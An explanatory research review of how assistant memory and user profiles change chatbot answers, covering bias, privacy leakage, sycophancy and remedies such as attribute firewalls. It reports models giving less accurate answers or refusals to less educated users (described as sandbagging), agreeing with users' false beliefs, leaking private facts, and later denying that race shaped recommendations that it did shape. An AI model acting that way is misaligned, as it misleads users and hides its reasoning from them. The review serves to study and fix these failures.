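The researchers preregistered 22 comparisons between groups, covering every question except one about restaurants. For each, they counted how often each group received each answer, measured the distance between the two sets of counts, and checked whether that distance was larger than in 10,000 random divisions of the same users. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found few significant differences. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, as most people would expect. Gemini also gave men and women different recommendations for credit cards and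 for neighborhoods to buy a house in. It tended to suggest cards with lower annual fees and neighborhoods with lower incomes to women, though these gaps were small.

Users would have liked some of the missing differences between answers. ChatGPT gave 387 people a usable answer about what to cook. It suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of them and Ethiopian food to four.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the questions with invented users. Following earlier research, they added "Keep in mind that I am Black", or the equivalent for another group, to the question. The same ChatGPT model recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of the invented Black users and 6% of the White ones, and *Little Women* to every invented woman and no invented man. It had recommended *Black Panther* to only one of the 400 real users, half of whom were Black. A researcher who ran only the test with invented users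 would have concluded that ChatGPT chooses films by race and gender, which was false for nearly all the real users.

The accounts still didn't all give the same answers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), a companion paper on the same 800 people, compared the answers from their accounts with those of the same models queried directly, without an account or a memory. Asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time when queried directly but only 35% of the time in people's accounts. Personal information, or something else about the apps, was changing the answers a great deal, but the changes didn't often follow race or gender.

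### How the clue reaches the model

The *Black Panther* contrast might have been specific to one phrase or film. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They signaled a user's gender, age or ethnicity in six ways and put 1,666 questions to seven models, collecting more than ten million responses. The tasks included giving medical and legal advice, suggesting salaries, checking medical claims and judging who was at fault in a quarrel.

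With eight tasks and three attributes, there were 24 chances for each kind of clue to produce a significant difference between groups.

| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The user states it in the message | 20 of 24 |
| Real earlier conversations, with no explicit mention | 9 of 24 |
| A name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

These results explain much of the disagreement between the studies. OpenAI stored a name with the user's settings, and that kind of clue had the least effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues put an explicit description of the user just before the question, which was the kind that had the most effect. Both findings could be correct for the situation each study tested.

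Which groups were affected also depended on the clue. Another clue produced the same set of differences in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations made a difference. On some tasks, stating that a user was Black moved the results in the opposite direction from conversations that Black users had written. A company that tests its assistant with explicit statements could therefore correct for a bias that its users don't experience and worsen one that they do.

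Weeber and colleagues think that a model treats an explicit statement about the user as a request to consider it. Someone who writes "I am 60" before asking what salary to seek probably wants her age considered. Models suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the age was explicit. A name or writing style doesn't seem to produce the same internal representation of the user as an explicit statement does.

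*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 biographies study, supports part of this. It found that two small open models refused Black users more often when the users stated their race, but not when the request was written in African American English. Answers to requests in the dialect did tend to be more negative on sensitive subjects.

For Maryam, though, the way she writes may matter more than anything she has said about herself. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) took real requests for writing help, originally in Chinese, had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and collected responses from 34 open models. Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly did not carry over into the responses, but weak vocabulary and muddled structure did. Improving one aspect of fluency by one level on a four-level scale raised response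 quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five.

That is a small effect for one aspect, but a hesitant writer may be weaker in several at once. Zhou and colleagues gave the models no facts about anyone, so memory did not cause the loss. They tested writing tasks, not questions about vaccines, and the invented translations may not resemble the English of someone whose first language is Persian.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

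Synthetic profiles are good for finding causes because a researcher can change one line of a profile, mark thousands of answers against a key, and attribute any fall in accuracy to that line. They also let a company that is about to release a new model find weaknesses before they harm anybody.

Tests that give the model a user profile exaggerate the effect for several reasons. The profile usually appears right next to the question, so it looks like part of the request, and a phrase such as "keep in mind" makes that explicit. The profiles also tend to describe caricatures. A real memory would also contain recipes, travel plans and household repairs, so one fact about schooling might have little influence.

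Supporters of synthetic tests can fairly reply that ChatGPT's saved memories mostly restated, in short, plain sentences, what users had written, and that "User left school at fifteen" is an explicit mention however it was saved. The model would normally receive it as background rather than in the question, so its effect may lie between that of a stored name and that of a statement in the message. The profiles in *The Personalization Trap* were also given as background, and they still lowered most models' scores.

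Field studies avoid the artificial profiles, but so far their tests have had little to do with Maryam's complaint. Nine of the 13 questions asked for recommendations, such as films and haircuts, which have no correct answer. The participants were Black and White Americans, and the researchers did not compare them by schooling, first language or country of birth. Only 60% of the ChatGPT users had any saved memories, so saved memories could not have affected the answers the others got. ChatGPT's newer memory draws on whole conversations and may leave far fewer people without a profile.

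The remaining four questions did have correct answers. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and two asked whether an action was morally acceptable. The researchers had picked questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers. On the medical questions, people's accounts gave a wider range of answers than the models did when queried directly, including wrong answers that the direct queries had never produced. Memory isn't the only possible cause, because the apps may have added their own instructions, but the result is a reason not to assume that models stay as accurate when their answers are personalized.

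Two medical questions can't show whether some groups get worse answers than others. With 200 people in each group, if 80% of one group got a correct answer to a question, the study would reliably have detected a difference only if fewer than about 68% of the other group did. The study would probably have missed a loss of five percentage points, which would matter greatly to Maryam.

To measure accuracy better, Wang and colleagues went back to simulation. They gave the models 514 MMLU questions along with the profile or chat history of ten simulated users. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated runs without user information, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any run without that information. They did not repeat this test with real accounts because of the cost.

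The field and synthetic studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The field study shows that chatbots in 2025 seldom varied their recommendations by the user's race or gender, and it is the better guide to that question. The synthetic studies show that describing the user can make a model less accurate, and no field data contradicts this. The loss of accuracy with Maryam's real account is probably smaller than the 2024 biographies suggest, because her account would contain weaker signs of her schooling, mixed with many other facts. It may still be large enough to matter on a question about her health.

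### Why a description of the user might do harm

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the accuracy losses come from the human ratings companies use to train their models. A rater who knows little about a subject may prefer a false answer that confirms what she already believes. A model trained on such ratings could learn to give more popular misconceptions to people who seem less educated, which researchers call sandbagging. This would explain why, in the main experiment, the losses were more consistent on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are common misconceptions. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 and Llama lost accuracy on SciQ instead for less educated users from the US, Iran and China.

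A model can learn to treat raters differently according to their education only if the training conversations contain clues to it, such as the raters' spelling or what they mention about their lives. This could happen without anyone planning it, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test whether it does. They also suggest that ratings could teach a model to refuse to answer people it might mislead, which would fit the remark about the small village. However, Eloundou and colleagues found that the later stages of training, which use such feedback, greatly reduced gender stereotypes. The same training might still make a model less truthful to people who left school early, even if it makes the model more polite to women.

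Stereotypes in the training data are another likely cause. Psychologists have found that native speakers of English tend to judge non-native speakers as less intelligent, less educated and less trustworthy, and a model trained on what people write may have absorbed the same judgment. Stereotypes explain Claude's mock broken English more easily than ratings do, since few raters would have rewarded it. It reads like a condescending writer's portrayal of a non-native speaker. But a stereotype absorbed by all models should push them in the same direction, and the small Qwen models often went the other way.

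Part of the loss may come from models overusing the profile rather than from prejudice. *The Personalization Trap* found that even wealthy and well-connected users got worse answers than users without a profile. Fang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering, and found that most of these models brought the profile into questions where it didn't belong and gave it too much weight.

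Under any of these explanations, the model could still have the right answer. Claude gave some users correct answers to the questions it refused to answer for others. In the study of identity-robust generation, the attribute firewall, the probe of a model's internal activity separated true from false answers about equally well for every identity, even though the answers the model expressed changed. If the model already has the right answer, a company can give Maryam a better answer about vaccines without teaching the model anything new about them.

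Fang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training two small models on 500 examples to prefer correct answers that acknowledged the profile was irrelevant over incorrect ones. With a profile present, Gemma 2 2B's score for emotional understanding rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users went from 5.5 points in favor of the advantaged to 2.3 points against them. But the model's general knowledge score also rose by nearly seven points, so it may have improved for reasons unrelated to profiles. It also became worse at following instructions.

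### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would test accuracy in real accounts. Researchers could recruit people who differ in schooling, first language and country of birth, and use a browser extension to ask each account the same factual questions with memory on and with memory off. The Princeton team used this method to measure political slant in election answers. Each participant would serve as their own comparison, so it wouldn't matter that people with different backgrounds normally ask different things. Because the extension would enter the questions, researchers could ask far more than the 13 that Wang and colleagues settled on after trial participants grew tired and dropped out.

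If 200 people who left school early and 200 graduates each contributed 50 questions, the study would have 10,000 comparisons per group. If memory made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in one case out of ten, the study could detect a difference of one to two percentage points between the groups.

The study would need two additions. With participants' consent, the researchers could copy some of the saved memories into test accounts and change a single line, such as the age at which someone left school, to find out which fact made the answers worse. They could also ask some questions in each participant's own words, to measure how much worse the answers get because of the way that person writes, an effect that would remain with memory off.

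A multiple-choice test can detect a false answer, but Maryam's vaccine answer could leave out the rare side effect without saying anything false. Doctors would have to list in advance what a complete answer contains, then mark each answer against the list without knowing whose account it came from.

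## Whether a model can tell which facts matter to a question

Suppose a company decides that Maryam's schooling may affect advice about evening classes but not the content of answers about vaccines. Software has to apply this rule to questions nobody foresaw, so the rule protects her only as well as the software judges relevance. An attribute firewall that lets relevant facts through depends on the same judgment. Researchers agreed with 98.8% of one firewall's decisions about identity terms, but judging relevance is much harder for an assistant with a hundred remembered facts.

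### What assistants reveal when they write for a user

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used ten invented users, each with about 147 recorded facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. It paired each user with about 45 writing tasks, such as asking a loan officer for a loan. A fact that is necessary in one message may be out of place in another. For each task, the tested model received all the facts about the user and wrote the message. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts that the message stated.

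With this many facts and tasks, ten users require more than 60,000 decisions about which facts belong in which message. The researchers had GPT-5 make each decision ten times in each of three roles taken from surveys of attitudes to privacy. One role distrusts organizations that ask for personal information, one weighs benefits against intrusion, and one is unconcerned. They kept a decision only if all three roles agreed. The average task had about seven facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out.

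| Model | Facts revealed where they don't belong | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The 69% does not mean that most messages went wrong. A fact counts as revealed if it appears even once where it doesn't belong, in any task and in any of five attempts at that task. If p is the chance that a single message wrongly reveals a fact, the chance that at least one of n messages does so is

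1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A typical fact was out of place in about 26 tasks, or 130 messages. A model that revealed it in 1% of those messages, independently each time, would score about 73%. The measure therefore describes the share of a user's private facts that a model reveals in at least one wrong place over long use. For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. The last increase also shows that what the model reveals depends partly on chance, since it revealed different facts in response to the same prompt.

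Some of the errors were crude, such as a message telling a landlord that the user's nursing license had been suspended and one giving a personnel department the file number of a divorce case. GPT-5 made subtler errors in messages to a financial aid office, which included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed but also 14.3% of those it didn't. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, because the model finds the right subject but can't reliably separate the necessary details from the rest.

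GPT-5 had also supplied the labels, so it revealed a quarter of the facts it had itself judged out of place in some context. Apparently it can make the judgment when asked, but doesn't apply it consistently while writing. The instruction to consider the memories when constructing its response may also have contributed.

All of this concerns disclosure to other people, so it bears only indirectly on Maryam's vaccine answer. DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, so it would have counted nothing if a model had shortened an explanation because of her schooling. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that a fact can shape a model's text without being stated in it. The researchers told models to keep a number secret, asked them for harmless texts, and recovered every two-digit number from the texts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

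### Facts that stray into the user's own answers

*PersistBench* tests what models tell the users themselves. Each of its 500 cases has a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, the memories come from other parts of the user's life and shouldn't affect the answer. In another 200, they record a belief or an identity, and the question calls for a neutral reply. In the remaining 100, a good answer needs at least one of the memories, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring them all.

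| Model | Facts leaked between domains | Agreement induced by memory | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These are failure rates. A model had three attempts at each leakage or agreement case and failed the case if any attempt went wrong. It had only one attempt at each case that tested whether it used a helpful memory.

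Leakage was worst from memories of education and formative experiences into questions about health, at 61% across the models, which is almost exactly Maryam's situation. Models also applied a user's traits to other people. If Maryam asked which vaccines her neighbor's daughter needed, a model might assume the girl grew up in Iran.

The failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that would cause failures. When they randomly shuffled the memories among the cases, the rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original values. Most questions probably resemble the shuffled cases more than the chosen ones. Failure is most likely when a memory and a question share a theme or a phrase.

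A model that rarely leaks facts may simply make little use of memory. GPT-4o leaked in only 13% of cases, but it failed to make full use of a helpful memory more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid leaks without neglecting useful memories. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that many could state a user's preference but failed to act on it, particularly in health and emotional matters.

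*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions, written for 20 users with long recorded histories, to test for three faults. The first is irrelevance, which includes falling for "baiting" questions that only sound as if they concern the user. The second is repetition, or giving nearly the same answer to different questions. The third is sycophancy, which covers accepting false statements, taking the user's side in moral disputes, and confirming memories of things that never happened. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100 (higher is better) with no memory, with simple retrieval of related entries, and with MemU, a more elaborate memory system.

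| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Baiting questions | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| False statements | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Moral disputes | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Invented memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

Hu and colleagues tested six models with four memory systems, and adding memory always lowered overall scores, by between 26% and 61%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 70.6 without memory to 33.1 with MemU, and Qwen3-32B went from 72.9 to 34.3 with MEMOS. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't bring up her hobbies. The result for false statements is more worrying, because GPT-4o-mini's score dropped by more than half even though the question contained the same error with and without memory.

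MemU and MEMOS, which summarize what a user has said or link events, generally did worse than simple retrieval. This result may be relevant to ChatGPT's newest memory, which also combines many conversations, although the test used much older models.

### Why models overuse what they remember

Hu and colleagues trace the problem partly to eager retrieval. A memory system usually passes on the entries most similar to the question, even if none is close. In one of their test cases, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages. The system could easily return something about kitchen tools because no stored entry is more similar to the question, and the model then has to ignore it.

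The other cause is how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. Language models compute attention weights, which determine how strongly each piece of text affects the next step of processing. Hu and colleagues found that memories received more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is an imperfect guide to what caused an answer, but this finding fits the fall in scores.

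Stricter retrieval would help with HTTP but not with baiting questions. The memories that MemU returned for those were about 80% similar to the question but still didn't belong in the answer. Similarity only indicates that two texts are about the same kind of thing. *Memadapter* (2026) explains that MemSyco-Bench, the test of sycophancy caused by memory, distinguishes between being related to a question and the stricter requirement of being valid evidence for the answer. A user's distrust of vaccines is closely related to her question about their safety, but it isn't evidence of how safe they are.

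This helps explain why relevance filters do so little to reduce sycophancy. A user's opinion about vaccines is relevant to a question about vaccines, so a filter would let it through.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy keeps every memory but sorts them by topic. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model put each memory under a heading such as health, education or finance. They drew on contextual integrity to choose eleven headings, and in the version that worked best, the model could add others. If Maryam asked about vaccines, the model would still receive the memory of her schooling, but under "Education". The researchers compared sorting with other remedies on seven models, using the *PersistBench* cases.

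| Remedy | Facts leaked between domains | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|
| None, one plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Memories sorted by domain | about 47% | 20.7% |
| Instruction to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Sorting and instruction together | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Sorting memories under headings doesn't reduce helpfulness, and leakage fell in all seven models, but nearly half the cases still failed. Sorting works worst for memories that belong under two headings, such as a letter to Maryam's mother about diabetes. Instructing models to ignore memories halved leakage but led to about eight more missed memories per hundred cases. In *PersistBench*, instructing models to use memories actively in every response had the opposite effect.

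Filtering by similarity has the most serious drawbacks of the remedies. It might well exclude the fact that the woman takes the contraceptive pill, because a note about contraception has few words in common with a question about St John's wort and low mood.

*PersistBench* also tested having a separate model choose which memories to pass on, which is the closest of these remedies to an attribute firewall. This helped, but leakage still occurred in 31% of cases, down from 50%, and missed memories rose from 19% to 27%.

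*PersistBench* also tested more careful wording, using an automatic process that repeatedly rewrote the instructions in response to the models' failures. The final instructions told models to separate relevant from irrelevant memories and never to treat a user's opinions as facts, and they struck a good balance on five models. Hannoon and colleagues tried the same wording on their seven models, only one of which was among those five. Leakage averaged 56.2%, the same as with the ordinary instructions. A company may therefore have to rewrite its instructions for each new model.

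Sorting barely reduced sycophancy, from 96.5% to about 95%. In *OP-Bench*, asking a model to check its memories first, or condensing them, raised scores by up to 20%. But the methods with the largest gains often made the model worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall raised scores by at most 6.7%.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, argue that the model writing the answer should not decide which facts to use, because it will use whatever helps it finish the task. They propose that the memory system control which facts the model receives. In their tests, too, such controls reduced inappropriate disclosure but made answers less helpful.

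A different approach is to learn from users what they consider good use of memory. Companies train assistants partly with reward models, which predict the answer that people would prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built one from the choices of 87 ChatGPT users, who compared answers written with and without their own memories. A language model scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as whether the memories are relevant and whether an answer assumes more than they support. The probability that the user prefers the answer with memory is then

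p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where each x is the difference between the answers on one feature, each w is a weight learned from people's choices, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

This reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among users it had not learned from. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 58.1% of the time when asked directly. GPT-5.2 picked the answer with memory in 67.2% of comparisons when it judged each pair in both orders, whereas people picked it in 45%.

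Nobody has yet reported training an assistant with the new reward model, so how much this would reduce helpfulness is unknown. One risk is that an assistant could score higher by padding its answers, because the model's two largest weights are for more headings and longer answers, ahead of anything to do with memory.

### Whether newer models do better

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the older GPT-4o on all three *PersistBench* measures. Leakage fell from 13% to 4%, and missed memories fell from 53% to 23%. But newer or larger models don't always leak less. Grok 4 leaked in 86% of cases, and the larger of two GPT-OSS models leaked more than the smaller. Letting a model reason before answering reduced leakage for Kimi K2 but increased it for Qwen3.

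Targeted training may be more dependable. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that trains models to keep the facts a task needs and hold back the rest. It improved both abilities at once compared with other training methods.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in August 2026, using 200 synthetic users built from anonymized social media activity. The models were asked questions that needed no personal information. In some cases, the user's history contained a sensitive event, such as a miscarriage or a job loss, that the answer should not bring up. A higher score means the model showed better restraint.

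| Model and form of memory | General questions | Sensitive events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, searching files | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, searching files | 81.9 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.5, searching files | 85.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, full history | 85.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.5, written summary | 77.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 75.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written summary | 78.0 | 60.2 |

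Replacing the full history with a summary made GPT-5.5 less restrained and Gemini 3.5 Flash more restrained. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats whatever is in a summary as safe to use, while Gemini treats it more as background. A memory design that protects users of one model could therefore expose users of another.

The crude errors look temporary. GPT-5.2 leaked in only 4% of cases that researchers had selected for difficulty, and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked little while still using memory well. Agreeing with the user's beliefs is a more persistent problem, since even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the cases that tested for it. Choosing among details within the right subject may also be a persistent problem, but there are no results from newer models.

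Growing memories also counteract improvements in models. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of facts GPT-5 needed for a message constant while adding more that didn't belong in it, and violations rose steadily. Companies have released newer models since these tests, but have also been giving their assistants more to remember.

### When people disagree about what is relevant

*CIMemories* scored only about 90 of a user's 147 facts for an average task. The other 56 or so had no agreed label, because GPT-5's labels were uncertain or differed across the three attitudes to privacy it simulated. Real people might agree with each other more or less than these simulations did. But if even some of the disagreement exists among real people, no model could handle all those facts in a way that satisfies everyone.

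People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of answers again three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even when they had first found one answer much better, they chose it again only 74% of the time. The reward model's 72.8% may therefore be close to the best possible on such judgments, though ten people are too few to be sure.

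Putting a divorce file number in a letter about benefits is an error, and better training should make it rarer. But sensible people disagree about whether a model should use Maryam's schooling to decide how plainly to explain something to her, and training it on the average opinion would only impose the majority's taste on her.

There is some evidence that an assistant could tell the two situations apart and so treat them differently. On the quarter of comparisons where the reward model was most confident, its accuracy rose to 88.8%. An assistant that could estimate its own uncertainty similarly well could decide the clear cases itself and ask Maryam about the others.

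## Four designs compared on one user

An assistant that asks Maryam about doubtful cases still needs a design for handling the rest. The simplest is full memory, in which the software gives the model everything it has stored about her and relies on it to ignore whatever is irrelevant to her question. An attribute firewall, applied here to both her question and the stored facts, removes details about her identity, such as her birthplace and schooling, unless the correct answer depends on them. A context check gives the model a fact only if the new question fits the setting in which she shared it. User-visible memory lets Maryam read what the assistant has stored and decide what it may use.

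Suppose the assistant has stored four facts about her. She was born in Iran, left school at fifteen, kept the books for a dress shop for nine years, and is allergic to nuts. She mentioned the bookkeeping while working on a CV and the allergy while planning a birthday cake. She has read the list and blocked the fact about her schooling, because she is tired of simple explanations, but left the other three on.

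### Which facts get through

| Question | Full memory | Attribute firewall | Context check | Maryam's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do I need a visa for this trip? | All four | Birthplace, job, allergy | Birthplace | Birthplace, job, allergy |
| Why do farmers use ammonium nitrate? | All four | Job, allergy | None | Birthplace, job, allergy |
| What does my low iron result mean? | All four | Job, allergy | Allergy; schooling for wording only | Birthplace, job, allergy |
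| What salary should I ask for? | All four | Job, allergy, perhaps schooling | Job, schooling | Birthplace, job, allergy |
| What should I cook tonight? | All four | Job, allergy | Allergy | Birthplace, job, allergy |

These entries are deductions from how the designs work, not measurements, and they leave out the mistakes real software would make. The table omits her second language because her spelling reveals it in every question, whichever design the company chooses.

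**Visa.** All four designs allow the assistant to use her birthplace, so it can mention the special rules that some countries have for Iranian citizens. If she had blocked Iran instead of her schooling, the fourth design might have given her only the general rule.

**Chemistry.** Full memory and her own settings both let the model use her birthplace, which can't improve the explanation. The model may well ignore it. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on multiple-choice questions under different identities, and only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference. But the paper assigned the identity to the model ("You are a migrant"), not to the user, and a multiple-choice test can't detect a guarded answer about explosives. Full memory can also lead the model to add unneeded material to a correct answer. In the stress test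 by Wang and colleagues, some models answered a factual question and then added personal advice, such as mental health resources, even when the user had only asked what a balance sheet shows. Blocking her birthplace avoids these risks without making the answer worse.

**Blood test.** Advice on low iron often recommends nuts, so her allergy changes which advice is correct, and every design allows its use. The designs differ in how they treat her schooling. With full memory, it could affect both the list of causes and the wording. The firewall and her own settings keep it out, so she should get the whole list, though perhaps in difficult English. The context check lets it affect only the wording. There is some evidence that a stated attribute can change medical advice. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended medical attention to older users over ten percentage points more often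 when their age was explicit, although doctors had checked that the right answers did not depend on such facts.

**Salary.** Careers advisers routinely ask about education, so the context check allows her schooling, which could lower the suggested figure despite her nine years of experience. The firewall might allow it too, because education plausibly affects pay and Zhang and colleagues instruct their model to keep any term it is unsure about. Her birthplace may also affect the figure. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary to request for jobs in Denver, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups showed significant differences. The models tended to suggest higher figures for expatriates and lower ones for refugees, and a model could take someone born in Iran for either.

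Her name is also a problem, because a design that filters only the assistant's memory of her leaves her name in her account. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. Every model suggested a lower salary target to women, by $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Maryam could check a salary figure against job advertisements, but she would be unlikely to notice that stock options were lower on her list than on a man's. The names were all typical of White Americans, so the study doesn't show how the models would respond to an Iranian name.

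**Cooking.** With full memory or her own settings, the assistant might suggest Persian food because of her birthplace. One obvious choice, the stew fesenjan, contains walnuts, so a system that retrieved her birthplace but missed her allergy could make her ill. A false memory would be a problem for every design. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian" and three weeks later won't suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. A firewall and a context check would both let that note through, because diet matters to a question about food. Only user-visible memory lets the user correct it beforehand.

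### What each design protects and what it costs

| | Full memory | Attribute firewall | Context check | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Useful facts that nobody thought to allow | Equal substance for different groups | The terms on which people shared a fact | The user's choice |
| Typical failure | Irrelevant or slanted use of a fact | Removes a fact that mattered | Misjudges whether a fact fits | Settings that are wrong or unread |
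| Who bears the failure | People who don't fit the stereotype of their group | People whose identity changes the right answer | People whose questions cross contexts | People with little time, skill or English |
| Outside checks | Only by comparing answers | Easy if the company records each removal | Possible, but testers must agree on the norms | Easy for the controls, hard for their effect |
| Extra cost | Longer input for the model | A few more model calls per question | More calls per fact or per question | Little computing, but much of the user's time |

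A company might choose full memory because it is cheap to run and its failures are hard to see. A firewall's decisions are easier to examine, but only for an auditor with the company's records. A user who gets a worse answer because the firewall removed something can't notice the problem any more easily than a user whose answer was slanted.

ConMem shows that checking memories can require many model calls and still be unreliable. Before the software stores a fact, a model invents three future questions: one the fact should help answer, one it shouldn't affect, and one where it could do harm. The model answers each question with and without the fact. In separate calls, the same model judges which answer is better and whether the fact caused the difference. The software adds up the results and stores the fact if the total is positive. This takes 14 model calls per fact. In the study by Dash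 and colleagues, ChatGPT accounts with memories had about 32 entries on average, so checking them all would take roughly 440 calls per user.

ConMem's decisions about 1,079 memories matched users' decisions 75% of the time. But users wanted to keep 72% of the memories, so storing everything would have done nearly as well. ConMem rejected only 39% of the memories users didn't want, and only 4 of the 31 that users rejected because the assistant would apply them in the wrong context. Better models would probably improve these figures, since GPT-5.6 reached 78% agreement. However, a decision made when a memory is stored can't suit every later question. Maryam's birthplace belongs in the visa answer but not in the chemistry answer, so the software has to decide again each time she asks a question.

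### Asking the user or stating an assumption

Any of these designs works better if the assistant can ask the user for missing facts. Before answering the visa question, it could ask Maryam which passports she holds, as it would ask anyone.

Asking questions has a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the assistant's answers then broke one of the stated requirements, such as the deadline.

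| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They were also more likely to accept an error on a subject the assistant had asked about (60%) than one on another subject (43%). Part of the effect may come from the assistant's answers, which followed the preferences people had just given, and the study can't separate this from the effect of being asked. Still, if the assistant asks Maryam about her passports and then gets the permitted length of stay wrong, she may be less likely to catch the mistake than if it had asked nothing. An assistant should therefore ask only about facts that would change its answer, and on matters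 like visas it should tell the user where to confirm the rule.

An assistant can avoid the extra message by stating its assumption: "I am assuming you hold an Iranian passport." Maryam can then correct it. If she doesn't, the assistant still shouldn't save the assumption as a fact, because silence doesn't mean that she agrees. In a pilot with eight people for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of agents with memory, participants usually didn't correct a personal detail when the agent mentioned it.

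Some assumptions are also better left unsaid. "I am assuming you had little schooling" would be insulting even if true, and asking how much detail she wants would give the assistant more useful information. For the visa, the assistant could also give one answer for travelers with an Iranian passport and another for those without.

Asking the model afterwards what shaped its answer is much less reliable. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues had seven models recommend universities and neighborhoods, then asked whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users it hadn't, the neighborhoods it had suggested were 17% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when users hadn't revealed their race. Every model's recommendations shifted for users who weren't White, even when the model denied any influence. Newer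 models may have the same weakness, because a model's account of its answer is just more generated text.

The company's software can keep a more reliable record, since it selects the facts before the model starts writing. The people interviewed about ChatGPT's memory wanted to see how memory influenced responses. This record would only partly show them that, because it would show that the model received the fact about her schooling but not whether that fact changed the answer. To find that out, somebody has to compare answers written with and without that fact.

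### A paired test as a routine check

In a paired test, a tester asks the same question with a fact present, absent and changed, and repeats each version many times. The version without the fact shows whether remembering it makes Maryam's answer worse.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the user's schooling affects the answer about low iron. Doctors have agreed that a complete answer mentions internal bleeding as a possible cause. The tester collects 100 answers for each version of the question, plus a second batch for the version that leaves out her schooling. The numbers are invented.

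| What the memory contains | Answers that mention bleeding |
|---|---|
| "Left school at fifteen" | 72 of 100 |
| Nothing about schooling | 90 of 100 |
| Nothing about schooling, second batch | 87 of 100 |
| "Has a university degree" | 91 of 100 |

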